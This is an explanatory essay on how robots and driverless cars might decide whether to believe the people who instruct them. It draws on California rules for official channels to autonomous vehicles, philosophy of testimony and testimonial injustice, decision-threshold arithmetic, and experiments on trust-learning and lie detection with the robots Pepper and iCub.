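A row of cones is also an order, and the people who placed it had the authority to give it, so no impostor was involved. Waymo had already recalled its cars for entering construction zones after similar incidents in May. According to its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car might fail to recognise the zone or might wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem, because a car that correctly identifies every cone and patrol car can still drive past them if its software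 gives something else higher priority.

Making cars less likely to obey people who look official would be the wrong response to the traffic break. A car that ignores a real closure may drive at speed towards someone working on the road, while obeying a fake one will probably make its passenger late.

### Direct channels from emergency officials

Officials can also reach driverless cars through the companies that run them. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, has required these companies to provide several such channels:

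- A telephone line for emergency officials, on which a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- A two-way voice device in each car, through which an official standing nearby can reach an operator within 30 seconds.
- Access for police and firefighters to any manual override system in the car, and training in how to use it.
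- A response to "emergency geofencing messages", which tell cars to leave or avoid an area. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

The law applies to cars with no human operator on board and exempts heavy commercial vehicles from the requirements for voice devices and override access. The official who sends a geofencing message to close an area decides how long the closure lasts and may extend it. A company whose cars violate the closure may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

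A direct channel doesn't by itself verify who is using it. The statute lets officials send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods" but doesn't specify how a company should check who sent them. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to supply everything needed to begin. It could use that time to enrol the official's agency and issue it with credentials to authenticate its messages.

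Digital signatures are one way to authenticate the messages. The agency holds a secret key, and the company has a matching public key. The dispatcher's software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the message and the time, and the company's software runs the check

verify(public key, message and time, signature)

The signature check fails if anyone alters the street name. Including the time lets the company reject a resent copy of last month's closure notice. A valid signature shows only that the sender had the key, just as a correct PIN shows only that someone knew the number, so an agency has to cancel the key quickly if a laptop holding it goes missing.

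Forging such a signature is far harder than buying a vest, and neither rain nor darkness affects the check. But a stolen key could do more damage than a vest, because someone could use it to send a false message that clears every driverless car from a district. The telephone line is also vulnerable, because a caller with a cloned voice might persuade an operator to immobilise a car. To check, the operator can hang up and ring the dispatch centre on a number already on file. The law's 30-second limit applies to answering the call, so the operator has time to do this before acting.

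Cars still have to understand gestures, mainly because they move too fast for an officer who steps into the road to wait for a message to go through the company. At 65 mph, a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds and nearly 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. Some traffic breaks would be over soon after the message reached the fleet. Planned roadworks leave plenty of time to send a notice, but they probably don't count as emergencies, which the law defines as sudden and unexpected. A separate signed list of planned closures would help, as long as the cars still stopped for cones that weren't on the list.

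For a road closure that lasts an hour, the company can rely on the authenticated message, so its cars don't have to judge whether a uniform is real. An officer's raised hand should stop the car immediately, with or without a message. If a person in uniform wants the car to do something unusual, such as drive the wrong way down a one-way street, the car can wait while an operator confirms this with the dispatch centre. Even then, the dispatcher may have the wrong street, and checking her signature won't reveal the mistake.

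## When is a person's word enough to act on?

A robot that knows who is speaking must still decide whether to believe them. Philosophers call this the problem of testimony, where "testimony" means any statement seriously meant to inform somebody, such as a witness's account in court or a porter's remark that the lift is broken. Since the 18th century they have disagreed about whether a listener needs a positive reason to believe a speaker or may believe anyone there is no reason to doubt.

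The disagreement matters most when a robot knows almost nothing about the speaker. If a stranger says the lift is broken, a robot that believes people by default will take the ramp, while one that needs positive reasons to believe them will keep heading for the lift unless it finds some.

### Asking for reasons

In *Of Miracles*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that people believe reports because they have usually found them to match the facts, not because anything in a report guarantees its truth. Their confidence should be only as strong as that experience. He lists signs that should weaken it, such as witnesses contradicting each other, having an interest in what they say, or speaking hesitantly or too forcefully. A hospital robot could use some of these signs. For example, a man who says that his doctor wants him to have the key to the drug drawer has an obvious interest in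 being believed.

Hume also weighs the claim itself. When somebody tells him that a dead man came back to life, he considers whether it is more probable that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken. Suppose a porter would certainly mention a fact if it were true, and would state it falsely on one occasion in 1,000 when it wasn't. Then

P(true | he says it) = P(fact) / (P(fact) + P(no fact) × 1/1,000)

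If the lift is out of order one day in 50, the porter's word makes it about 95% likely that the lift is broken. If there is one chance in 100,000 that the hospital has started letting visitors open the drug cabinet, the same porter's word makes that only about 1% likely.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a modern version of Hume's position. She rejects the idea that listeners may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy, and calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who understands language knows that lies and honest mistakes are common, so the mere fact that somebody said a thing isn't enough. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if two conditions hold:

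- The speaker is sincere, meaning that they believe what they say.
- The speaker is competent on the point, meaning that if they sincerely said it, it would be true.

Fricker says a listener may assume that a stranger is sincere without investigating first, as long as the listener stays alert for signs of insincerity and finds none. The listener may also assume that speakers are competent on everyday matters, such as their own name, workplace or breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, the listener needs to know something about this speaker's abilities. A robot could therefore accept a visitor's word that she came by bus, but not that a ramp will bear its weight. If a man tells a robot that guards medicine "I'm Dr Osei", he knows his own name, so the only doubt is whether he is sincere. The robot can't settle that from his words alone, because an impostor would say the same thing.

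The most damaging objection for a robot's designer is that people are bad at noticing insincerity. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) reviews research showing that detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour is hard, even for trained people and even when the liars are three years old. This counts against Fricker's view that a speaker's manner very often gives a lie away. A robot would learn little from scanning faces for signs of nerves, and would do better to consider whether the speaker was in a position to know the fact and whether they stood to gain from lying.

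Another objection is circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, critics point out that to confirm that people are generally honest, one might check Alice's statements against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, but then somebody has to vouch for Carly. Fricker agrees that nobody can justify relying on other people's word as a whole, but replies that a listener only needs grounds for believing a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

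### Believing by default

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the "principle of credulity". He reasoned that if this disposition came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them, but it is strongest in children, and experience limits it. He thought that God had given people both this disposition and an inborn disposition to tell the truth.

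According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tony Coady argued that most people have neither the time nor the resources to confirm what they have heard about history, medicine or biology, so requiring independent evidence would leave them with hardly any justified beliefs. A robot is in a similar position. It might check a porter's statement against the hospital's map and staff list, but those also came from other people. A robot that took nobody's word would have to measure the building itself, and it couldn't learn anyone's name that way.

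A rule of believing by default works poorly when the listener knows nothing about the source. The encyclopedia gives the examples of an anonymous blogger and a notebook, apparently in English, that aliens drop in front of a passer-by. The reader has no reason to doubt either, but it would be irrational to believe them. A robot could easily face the same problem if it found "Floor safe, drive on" written on an unsigned note taped to a door.

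Reid's own defence works poorly for robots, because a designer who makes a robot credulous can't also make people honest with it. Children are also not quite as credulous as he supposed. Sperber and colleagues report that even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before.

In practice, the two sides are closer than they seem. Some defenders of default belief require the listener to watch for reasons to doubt, and Elizabeth Fricker argues that constantly watching for anything suspicious is hardly different from assessing the speaker. On hybrid views, adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but young children are exempt because they haven't lived long enough to have any. A new robot doesn't need this exemption, because its designers can give it, from the first day, knowledge that a child takes years to learn, such as that people seldom lie about broken lifts. It can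 then believe ordinary remarks by default, as long as its checks are running and it doesn't treat the unsigned note as evidence.

### Checking the speaker and the statement

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", meaning alertness to the risk that others will misinform them. This vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to collide with them but still casually watch where everyone is going, and pay more attention when somebody staggers.

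People direct this vigilance at both the source and the content. A good source must be competent and benevolent, and both can vary with the subject and the audience. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is reliable about Japanese prints unless she is selling one. A robot would check a source by establishing who is speaking, whether they could have seen what they describe, and what they would gain if it acted. A porter who has just come from the third floor is a much better source on the lift there than a visitor who wants the robot out of the way.

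A listener can check the content of a statement by comparing it with what they already believe. A robot could compare "the lift is broken" with the lift's status signal, and "it's two o'clock, time for her tablets" with its clock and the patient's chart. If the statement conflicts with an existing belief, the right response depends on how strong the source and the belief each are. A listener can dismiss a drunk who reports a white elephant round the corner, and can accept a man's word that he is 29 even though he looks younger. When the source and the belief both seem reliable, the listener has to revise their view of one of them. If a nurse says that a corridor is clear and the robot's laser shows an obstacle, the robot should stop and look again before it revises its opinion of either.

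A designer can easily build a robot that skips both checks by accident. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, people read statements about invented vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people first accept what they read and only reject it afterwards. Later experiments found no automatic acceptance of statements whose falsity mattered to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". The effect in people may therefore be limited to trivia, but software can make the same mistake with any claim. If a robot stores "the lift is broken" as soon as it understands the words, an interruption could leave the claim in its memory as a fact. It should store "the porter said at 14:05 that the lift is broken", and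 add "the lift is broken" only once the claim has passed both checks.

### Trusting and merely relying

A robot that acts on the porter's word without proof trusts him in the sense that it is ready to act, but many philosophers mean more than that by trust. If a chair collapses under people who relied on it, they are disappointed but not betrayed. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers kept "betrayed" and forgot "let down". For Baier, trusting somebody means relying on their goodwill, so someone who expects a man to behave well only because he fears the police doesn't trust him.

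Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitments instead of motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she holds that a feeling of betrayal is warranted when trust turns out to be misplaced. Richard Holton's account of reliance is less demanding. To rely on something happening, a person has to plan on it but needn't believe it will happen. A robot can rely in this sense by taking the ramp on the supposition that the lift is broken, even if it puts the chance of that at only 60%.

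If trusting requires the capacity to feel betrayed, a machine without feelings never trusts anyone and only predicts what they will do. Hawley's view leaves slightly more room for robots to trust, because betrayal need only be a fitting response. Somebody who promises to catch a robot and then steps back has broken a commitment, whatever the robot feels. But the robot's owner is probably the one with a real grievance, and it seems hard to betray a machine that has nothing at stake. It is more natural to say that today's robots make predictions on behalf of people who trust.

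The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of trust adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. By that standard, a robot that checks the lift's status signal trusts the porter less than one that takes his word. The porter might find the check insulting, but a patient who depends on the robot for tablets is no worse off because of it.

Treating people as things to predict has a practical weakness, though. Unlike the weather, a deceiver can find out what a robot predicts and behave accordingly.

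### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a hospital robot is delivering linen when a porter says that the door at the far end of a covered walkway is unlocked. If he is right, the short cut saves one minute. If he is wrong, the robot has to turn back and queue for the lift, and loses 19 minutes. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the gain from acting on it if it is true, and C the cost of acting on it if it is false. On average, acting gains

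p × B − (1 − p) × C

Ignoring the porter gains nothing and costs nothing, so the robot should act only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A robot that thinks the porter is 90% likely to be right should believe him but not take the short cut, because taking it would add a minute per trip on average.

B has to include any harm that acting prevents. For the child who may be trapped behind a locked door, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000 if a death is 10,000 times as bad as a broken door.

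The calculation changes when checking is cheap. Suppose the walkway door has an electronic lock, and the robot can find out its state by radio in six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. If the lock always reports correctly, the average number of minutes saved is:

| Probability that the porter is right | Act at once | Ignore him | Check, then act if he is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.0 | 0 | −0.05 |
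| 50% | −9.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | −1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 |

Checking is better than ignoring the porter if it takes less time than p × B, and better than acting at once if it takes less time than (1 − p) × C. Here, checking is the best choice whenever p is between 10% and about 99.5%, so the robot hardly ever has to decide on the porter's word alone. If the check took longer than 57 seconds, it would never be worth making.

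These sums treat all gains and losses as if they belonged to the same person. If a visitor gets the extra minute and a patient waits the 19 minutes, the robot shouldn't simply subtract one from the other. A high probability of being right also doesn't give a person authority.

### How a deceiver beats the threshold

The robot has to estimate p from signs, such as a uniform or knowledge of the ward's layout. Suppose that 1,000 people with those signs make claims about doors, and 970 of them are telling the truth. The robot acts on every claim, because 97% is above its threshold, and saves 400 minutes overall (970 × 1 − 30 × 19). Then some pranksters learn which signs the robot accepts, acquire them, and add 60 false claims. Now only 91.5% of the claims are true, and the robot loses 740 minutes overall. It will keep estimating 97% until somebody updates its figures, which describe people who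 hadn't acquired the signs in order to be believed.

A deceiver who knows the threshold knows how convincing he has to be. He needs to push the robot's estimate past 0.95 only once, and he doesn't have to be credible in general or fake every sign to do it. If a refusal has no consequences, he can come back with a better story.

He can also lower the threshold. If he adds that a patient at the far end of the walkway needs the linen urgently, and the robot raises B from 1 to 171 on his word, the threshold drops from 95% to 10%. A robot should therefore take B and C from its own records where it can, instead of letting the speaker supply all three numbers.

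A deceiver can also exploit a listener who checks the content of a claim. Sperber and colleagues describe how a speaker who expects doubt can offer supporting facts and let the listener draw the conclusion. In their example, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Honest people often argue this way, but a deceiver can create the supporting fact himself. He can switch off the light above a lift, then truthfully point out that it is off to suggest that the lift is out of order.

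The best defence is evidence that he can't cheaply produce, such as the lock's own reply. The robot can also check some claims at random, including those well above the threshold. If a successful lie is worth G to the deceiver and getting caught costs him L, lying stops paying when the proportion of claims the robot checks is greater than

G / (G + L)

If a prank is worth 1 to someone who would lose 9 if caught, the robot can deter it by checking slightly more than one claim in ten. This works only on people whom the robot can identify and whom somebody will hold to account. Hume thought that witnesses deserve belief partly because people feel shame when caught in a lie, but an anonymous prankster has much less reason to fear that shame.

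### Whom a robot disbelieves unfairly

If a robot acts only on claims that meet a threshold for reliability, a small prejudice can make it ignore someone completely. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and 97% of porters' claims about doors are true, whatever the porter's accent. If the robot takes off three percentage points for a foreign accent, it rates those porters at 94% and ignores everything they say about doors.

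In *Testimonial Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007), a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker, calls this kind of wrong testimonial injustice. A speaker suffers it when prejudice makes a listener give them less credibility than they otherwise would. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, class or gender. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. The evidence shows that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury can't bring itself to believe him. Fricker stresses that the jurors both miss the truth and wrong the man telling it. She also notes that an accent can change how credible a speaker seems, sometimes enough to determine whether a listener believes them.

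A robot could pick up such prejudices from people's ratings of who looks honest. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. The correlation shows that first impressions are stable but not that they are accurate, so a robot trained on such ratings would learn whom people distrust on sight.

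A robot can be fair without believing everyone equally. Miranda Fricker holds that a listener must match how much they believe a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A four-year-old is a poor source on whether a chemical is safe but a good one on whether her foot hurts, so the robot should consider what she could know about the subject rather than discount everything she says because of her age. A foreign accent has no bearing on whether a speaker is right that a door is unlocked.

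A robot may fail to register what people with speech impairments say, and so never consider whether to believe them. Miranda Fricker, in an interview with Stephen Law, describes the most severe testimonial injustices as forms of silencing, in which a person's word "doesn't even register" with the hearer. A man whose speech is slurred after a stroke is in much the same position if the robot's software discards his words as noise, although nobody has judged his honesty. People whose accents are misheard more often by speech recognisers face a milder version of this problem.

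It is less clear whether the robot itself commits an injustice. Fricker excludes innocent mistakes, such as when a philosopher discounts a colleague's views on ethics because a website listed him under medicine. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker regards testimonial injustice as culpable, both as a failure of judgement and as a moral failure. A machine that can't be blamed may therefore be unable to commit one. Its makers can be blamed, particularly if they keep selling it after customers complain that it ignores them. Because every copy runs the same software, the same person may also be disbelieved at the hospital, the station and the shop. That resembles what Fricker calls systematic injustice, in which a prejudice follows someone from one part of life to another.

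Prejudice can also make a robot believe people too readily. Fricker doesn't usually count excess credibility as an injustice, but in a robot it is a security weakness, because an impostor can fake a confident manner and an upper-class accent. Ignoring accent when judging credibility would let the robot believe more honest porters and fewer impostors, so here reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other.

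A designer can measure how many true claims the robot ignores from each group of speakers, to see whether it treats some groups worse than others. When the robot can't make out what somebody said, it should record that as its own failure rather than lower its trust in the speaker, and offer another way to answer, such as pictures on a screen. It shouldn't wait for an answer if the person might be in danger. If a child cries out something that could be "my foot's under the wheel", the robot should stop and look, even if it understood very little of what the child said.

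## Can a robot learn from experience whom to trust?

A robot can judge a stranger by little more than the claim itself and signs such as a uniform. If it works with the same porters every day, it can also keep a record of who has told it the truth. Children learn to do this at about the time they start school, and roboticists have copied the idea and an experiment that psychologists used to study it.

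### Helpers and trickers

In 2011 the psychologists Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman tested 90 children: 30 three-year-olds, 30 four-year-olds and 30 five-year-olds. Each child watched videos of an adult trying to find a sticker in one of two boxes while another adult gave advice. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one. The same helper or tricker then told the child which box to choose in the child's own game.

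New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011) reports that three-year-olds trusted 94% of helpers and 91% of trickers, even after watching the trickers lie repeatedly. Four-year-olds could identify the liars but often took their advice anyway. Only five-year-olds used what they had seen when they played the game themselves. They had also become warier of honest people, and trusted helpers just 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

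Younger children have some ability to judge whom to trust. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already prefer the word of a kind speaker to that of a nasty one, though children didn't understand that a known liar's statement was false until they were four. In experiments by Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), three-year-olds mistrusted people after a single error, while four-year-olds kept track of how often each person was wrong. Yet Ronfard and Lane (2016) note that three- and four-year-olds tend to keep following one person even after that person gives several wrong answers in a row.

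These findings are compatible, because choosing the better of two informants is easier than rejecting the only one available. A robot usually faces the harder task, because it has only one informant, such as a porter, and nobody to compare him with.

### The same game with a robot

Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, put a humanoid robot called Pepper through a similar test. People took turns sitting opposite it at a table with two marked positions, a and b. Each person had instructions either always to help the robot or always to trick it. The robot got to know them one at a time:

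1. It took pictures of the person's face so that it could recognise them later.
2. The person put a sticker on a or b.
3. The robot asked where the sticker was, and the person told it.
4. The robot looked where the person had suggested and stored what it found.

Each person repeated steps 2 to 4 six times, putting the sticker on each mark three times. During these familiarisation rounds, the robot followed all advice, good or bad.

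The robot then built a separate Bayesian network for each person, which is a set of linked probabilities. The network has four nodes, and each can take the value a or b:

person's belief → person's advice → where the robot looks ← robot's belief

Each arrow means that one thing influences another. People's advice depends on where they think the sticker is, and the robot's search depends on their advice and on its own belief. Keeping a person's belief separate from their advice gives the robot a simple theory of mind, which is the ability to recognize that others may hold different beliefs from one's own. The network can then represent a tricker as someone who believes the sticker is at b but says it is at a.

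In the next stage, the person placed the sticker again and gave advice. The robot recognised the face, retrieved that person's network, entered the advice and calculated the probability that it should look in each place. When a helper said the sticker was at a, the network gave 0.65 for a and 0.35 for b, so the robot looked at a. When a tricker said the same, the probabilities were reversed, so the robot looked at b and found the sticker.

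The 0.65 isn't a success rate. The robot always looks in the more probable place, so it would have done the same with 0.99. The figure is low because the robot has seen so little of each person, as a short calculation shows. When a helper says a, the robot doesn't yet know where the sticker is, so it averages two equally likely cases:

- If the sticker is at a, the robot has three rounds to go on, and looking at a was right in all of them. Adding one imaginary round for each place, so that three rounds don't produce certainty, gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.
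- If the sticker is at b, the robot has nothing to go on, because the helper has never said a when the sticker was at b. The probability is therefore 0.5.

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Vanderbilt's team had also asked the children what the adults were thinking. In the robot's version, the robot looked at the sticker and used the network to predict what the person would say and believe. With the sticker at a, it gave a probability of 0.62 that a helper would say a, and 0.38 that a tricker would. The paper's text and table differ on what the robot expected the tricker to believe. The table gives a probability of 0.57 that the tricker believes the sticker is where it really is. This makes more sense, because a tricker has to know where the sticker is to give the wrong answer every time.

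Vinanzi and colleagues also ran a version with an immature theory of mind, to imitate children under five. When a tricker's advice turned out to be wrong, this version recorded that the tricker had believed the advice. It ended up with the same probabilities for trickers as for helpers, including a 0.65 probability of looking where a tricker told it to. It learned nothing about deceit from finding six empty marks in a row, because it stored each one as evidence that the person was sincere.

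The robot matched the children's results. Children presumably grow from one stage to the next, but the researchers set the robot's stage by choosing which version of the program to run. The robot learned who the trickers were, but its programmers had already given it the idea that people can say what they don't believe.

The better version also has a weakness that couldn't show up in this game. It treats all misleading advice as deception, assuming that the person believes the opposite of what they said. It therefore can't distinguish trickery from honest error, although Vinanzi and colleagues write that estimating a person's belief lets the robot do so. The assumption always held in the game because people had placed the sticker themselves. In a hospital, however, the robot would wrongly treat a porter as deceptive for directing it to a lift that the porter didn't know had just broken down.

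### A trust score

To compare networks, the researchers reduce each one to a single number. They start with p, the probability that the person would say a if the sticker were at a. Networks trained on 10,000 rounds gave p = 0.75 for a perfect helper and p = 0.25 for a complete tricker. The researchers stretch this range so that it runs from −1 to +1:

T = 2 × (p − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) − 1 = 4p − 2

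After six rounds, the helper's score is 4 × 0.62 − 2 = +0.48, and the tricker's is 4 × 0.38 − 2 = −0.48. At p = 0.5 the score is zero, and the robot chooses at random.

Only the sign of the score affects where the robot looks. The robot updates its network for a person after every encounter, and the sign changes when bad encounters come to outnumber good ones, or the reverse. The sign is enough for a game in which a wrong guess does no harm, but a robot in charge of a medicine cabinet would also have to compare the person's credibility with the threshold for the particular act.

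### First impressions

When the robot meets someone new, it builds a network for them from memories of other people. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted memories to fade with time and surprising ones, such as betrayals, to last longer. The program therefore gives each remembered act an importance:

importance = |I − H| / (t + 1)

Here t is the number of time steps since the act. I measures how surprising the act was for that person and equals −log₂ of the proportion of their acts that were of the same kind. H is the average of I over all that person's acts. The program forgets an act whose importance is 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of an act whose importance is above that and up to 0.3, two copies up to 0.6, and three above 0.6.

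Suppose a nurse has told the robot the truth seven times and lied once. For simplicity, this example ignores which mark the sticker was on. The lie is one-eighth of her acts, so I is 3 for the lie and 0.19 for each honest act. The average, H, is 0.54. When t is 4, the importance of the lie is 2.46 / 5 = 0.49, so the program keeps two copies of it. An honest act of the same age scores 0.35 / 5 = 0.07 and gets one copy.

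This formula would give odd results if the robot used it for long enough. The robot would forget an honest act after about 70 time steps but remember the lie for about 490. In between, the robot would carry over only the nurse's one lie to its judgment of strangers, even though she was mostly honest. If someone had lied seven times and told the truth once, the robot would eventually remember only the truthful act.

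To form a first impression of a stranger, the program samples five of these memories. It adds a mirror image of each, with the same honesty but the sticker on the other mark, and builds the stranger's network from all ten. The researchers chose ten because fewer would have made the robot gullible and more would have made it slow to change its mind.

Vinanzi and colleagues tested this in simulations where the robot first got to know a group of eight people. The groups ranged from all helpers to all trickers, and for each one the researchers generated 100 networks for a newcomer. Robots that had mostly met helpers tended to trust the newcomer, and those that had mostly met trickers tended not to. The researchers compare this to the psychologist Erik Erikson's theory that infants learn from the care they receive whether the world is dependable.

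This may be a reasonable guess about strangers in general, but it can be unfair to a particular stranger. If three of the five sampled memories are lies, a newcomer starts with six bad encounters and four good ones that they had no part in. They have to tell the truth three times before the robot trusts them, and the first two times it will do the opposite of what they say.

A robot that people have always treated well makes the opposite mistake. All ten borrowed memories are good, so it would follow a con man's first ten lies. The robot ties each person's record to their face, so it would also give a stranger's score to a known liar it failed to recognise. If he could pass for a trusted nurse, perhaps with a photograph, he would get her score.

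In other research, a virtual robot used cameras to sort people into types, then applied what it had learned about some members of a type to new ones. This is more precise than treating all strangers alike, but its reliability and fairness depend on which features define a type. A robot that sorts people by clothing can be fooled by a deceiver who dresses as a type it trusts. If it sorts them by face, a few dishonest people could make the robot distrust everybody who resembles them, including honest people who can't change their faces.

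### How a deceiver can use the record

In the experiment with Pepper, people either always helped or always tricked the robot. Real deceivers are rarely so consistent. A man who wants a robot to believe him about something important can first tell it the truth about things that don't matter. After 20 true remarks, he can tell 20 lies, and the robot will act on every one. The robot starts choosing at random only after the 20th lie, when the totals of true and false statements match.

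One remedy is to give older encounters less weight. Suppose each encounter counts 80% as much as the one after it. After 20 honest acts and three lies, the honest acts still narrowly outweigh the lies, by about 2.5 to 2.4. After a fourth lie, the robot stops trusting the person. It has believed four lies, instead of the 20 it would have believed if every encounter counted equally. But the same weighting lets a known liar win back the robot's trust with four true remarks.

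The robot could also give lies more weight than honest acts. If one lie counted as much as ten true statements, 20 true statements would offset only two lies. But this would be harsh on people who make mistakes. A nurse who was right about 90 things and wrong about ten would have 90 points in her favour and 100 against her, so the robot would distrust her.

The robot would do better to record what each claim was about and how much depended on it. Honesty about the weather is weak evidence that someone won't lie to get morphine. The robot could require a good record on claims of similar importance, which would take a deceiver more effort to build. But many honest visitors would have no such record, so the robot would have to check their claims another way.

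The robot also needs to find out that it was lied to. In the sticker game it finds out within seconds, but a hospital robot may never learn whether "her doctor said she could have this" was true. If it counts every claim that nobody has contradicted as honest, a deceiver can keep a perfect record by lying only about things the robot can't check. The robot should therefore leave unchecked claims out of the record.

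A tricker can also exploit the robot's distrust, because the robot does the opposite of what he says. This works as long as he keeps lying, but once he notices, he can mislead the robot by telling it the truth. If his record has 20 more lies than honest acts, he can say exactly where the sticker is 20 times, and the robot will look in the wrong place each time. The method also works only when there are two possibilities. If a liar says that the tablets are in drawer four of a ten-drawer cabinet, the robot learns only which drawer not to open. A robot would usually do better to disregard claims from someone it distrusts and look for other evidence.

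A deceiver can also damage another person's record of honesty. If a porter tells the robot that a door is unlocked, a prankster who overhears can lock it before the robot arrives. The robot would record that the porter deceived it, and after a few repetitions it would do the opposite of whatever he told it.

### Distrusting someone's ability

Many honest people deserve less trust at a particular task. In their survey *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that helps somebody set a table. If the robot learns that the person often drops dishes, it can offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The robot keeps trusting the person with whatever they do well, which a single trust score for each person wouldn't allow.

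A robot can also base its trust in a partner on how much computing it has to do while working with them. *Advancing Humanoid Robots for Social Integration*, by Taliaronak, Lange and colleagues, starts from a model of this kind and extends it to take account of social cues such as gestures. A partner who makes a task easier may well be competent, but a deceiver could also save the robot a lot of computing by giving it a simple, false answer.

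Few researchers have tested such methods against people trying to defeat them. The survey began with 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023 and kept 101 that had a mathematical model of trust and an experiment to test it. Some of these models estimate how much people trust a robot, and others estimate how much the robot should trust somebody else ("artificial trust" in the survey). The largest group, 32 papers, concerned people and robots working together, usually towards a common goal. Only five used a humanoid robot as the one doing the trusting, and none used a self-driving vehicle, although driverless cars already have to respond to people who direct traffic.

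### Lie detection from eyes and timing

A record of past conduct doesn't help a robot catch someone's first lie, so some researchers have tried to have robots detect lies as people tell them. The usual theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent. The effort should show in slower answers and wider pupils.

Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues tested this in *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (2019) with 28 people, and analysed the data from 26. Each participant watched two videos of robberies. For one, they had to tell the truth to bring the criminals to justice, and for the other they had to lie to protect a relative. After each video, a human and a humanoid robot called iCub each asked them ten questions, such as what the suspect was wearing. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and knew that their pay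 depended on how well they kept to their role.

People took longer to answer when they were lying, whether the interviewer was human or a robot, and their pupils were wider on average. The researchers trained a program on these and other measurements from 80% of the participants, then tested it on the rest. It classified 69% of answers correctly. The researchers cite an average of 65% for experienced professionals such as police officers, but that figure comes from different lies in different circumstances, so it doesn't show that the program is better.

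Accuracy also doesn't show how often the program wrongly flags honest people. The researchers tuned it to miss as few lies as possible because they thought a missed lie could do more damage than a false alarm. It caught 82% of the lies but classified 44% of the true answers as lies.

A later experiment with iCub replaced the interrogation with a card game, in which 39 people took part and 34 provided usable data. The robot asked each player to describe six picture cards and to lie about one. It picked the card for which the player's pupils were widest on average as the lie, and was right 88.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. In a second round, players could lie about any number of the cards. The robot judged each description separately, using what it had learned about that player's eyes, and its accuracy fell to 70.8%. Since 45% of the descriptions were lies, a robot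 that called every description true would have scored about 55%.

| Test | Accuracy | Lies caught | True statements classified as lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation, new people, both interviewers | 69% | 82% | 44% |
| Interrogation, new people, robot's questions only | 65% | 88% | 58% |
| Interrogation, different people and questions | 63% | 68% | 42% |
| Interrogation, new answers from people in the training data | 73% | 71% | 24% |
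| Card game, second round | 70.8% | 57% | about 17% |

The program flagged fewer honest people as suspect when it had already measured each person both telling the truth and lying. A care robot that lives with someone for years might be able to take such measurements, but it would first need a set of that person's statements that were known to be lies.

The conditions in these tests were also unusually favourable. Everyone wore eye-tracking glasses in a room with steady artificial light, and for the interrogation the researchers timed the answers by hand because their software sometimes mistimed them. Pupils respond to light and to some medicines, so lies would be much harder to detect in a sunny ward with patients on painkillers. In the card game, players had to invent each lie on the spot. An impostor who has practised saying "I'm the new nurse" may need no more effort to say it than a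 real nurse would. An honest patient recovering from a stroke may also take several seconds to answer.

Lies are also much rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. Suppose a hospital robot hears 1,000 claims a day, of which ten are lies, and that it performs as well as the program did on new people. It would catch about eight of the lies and accuse honest people about 436 times. Classifying a claim as a lie multiplies the odds that it is one by

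0.82 / 0.44 = 1.9

which raises the probability from 1% to just under 2%.

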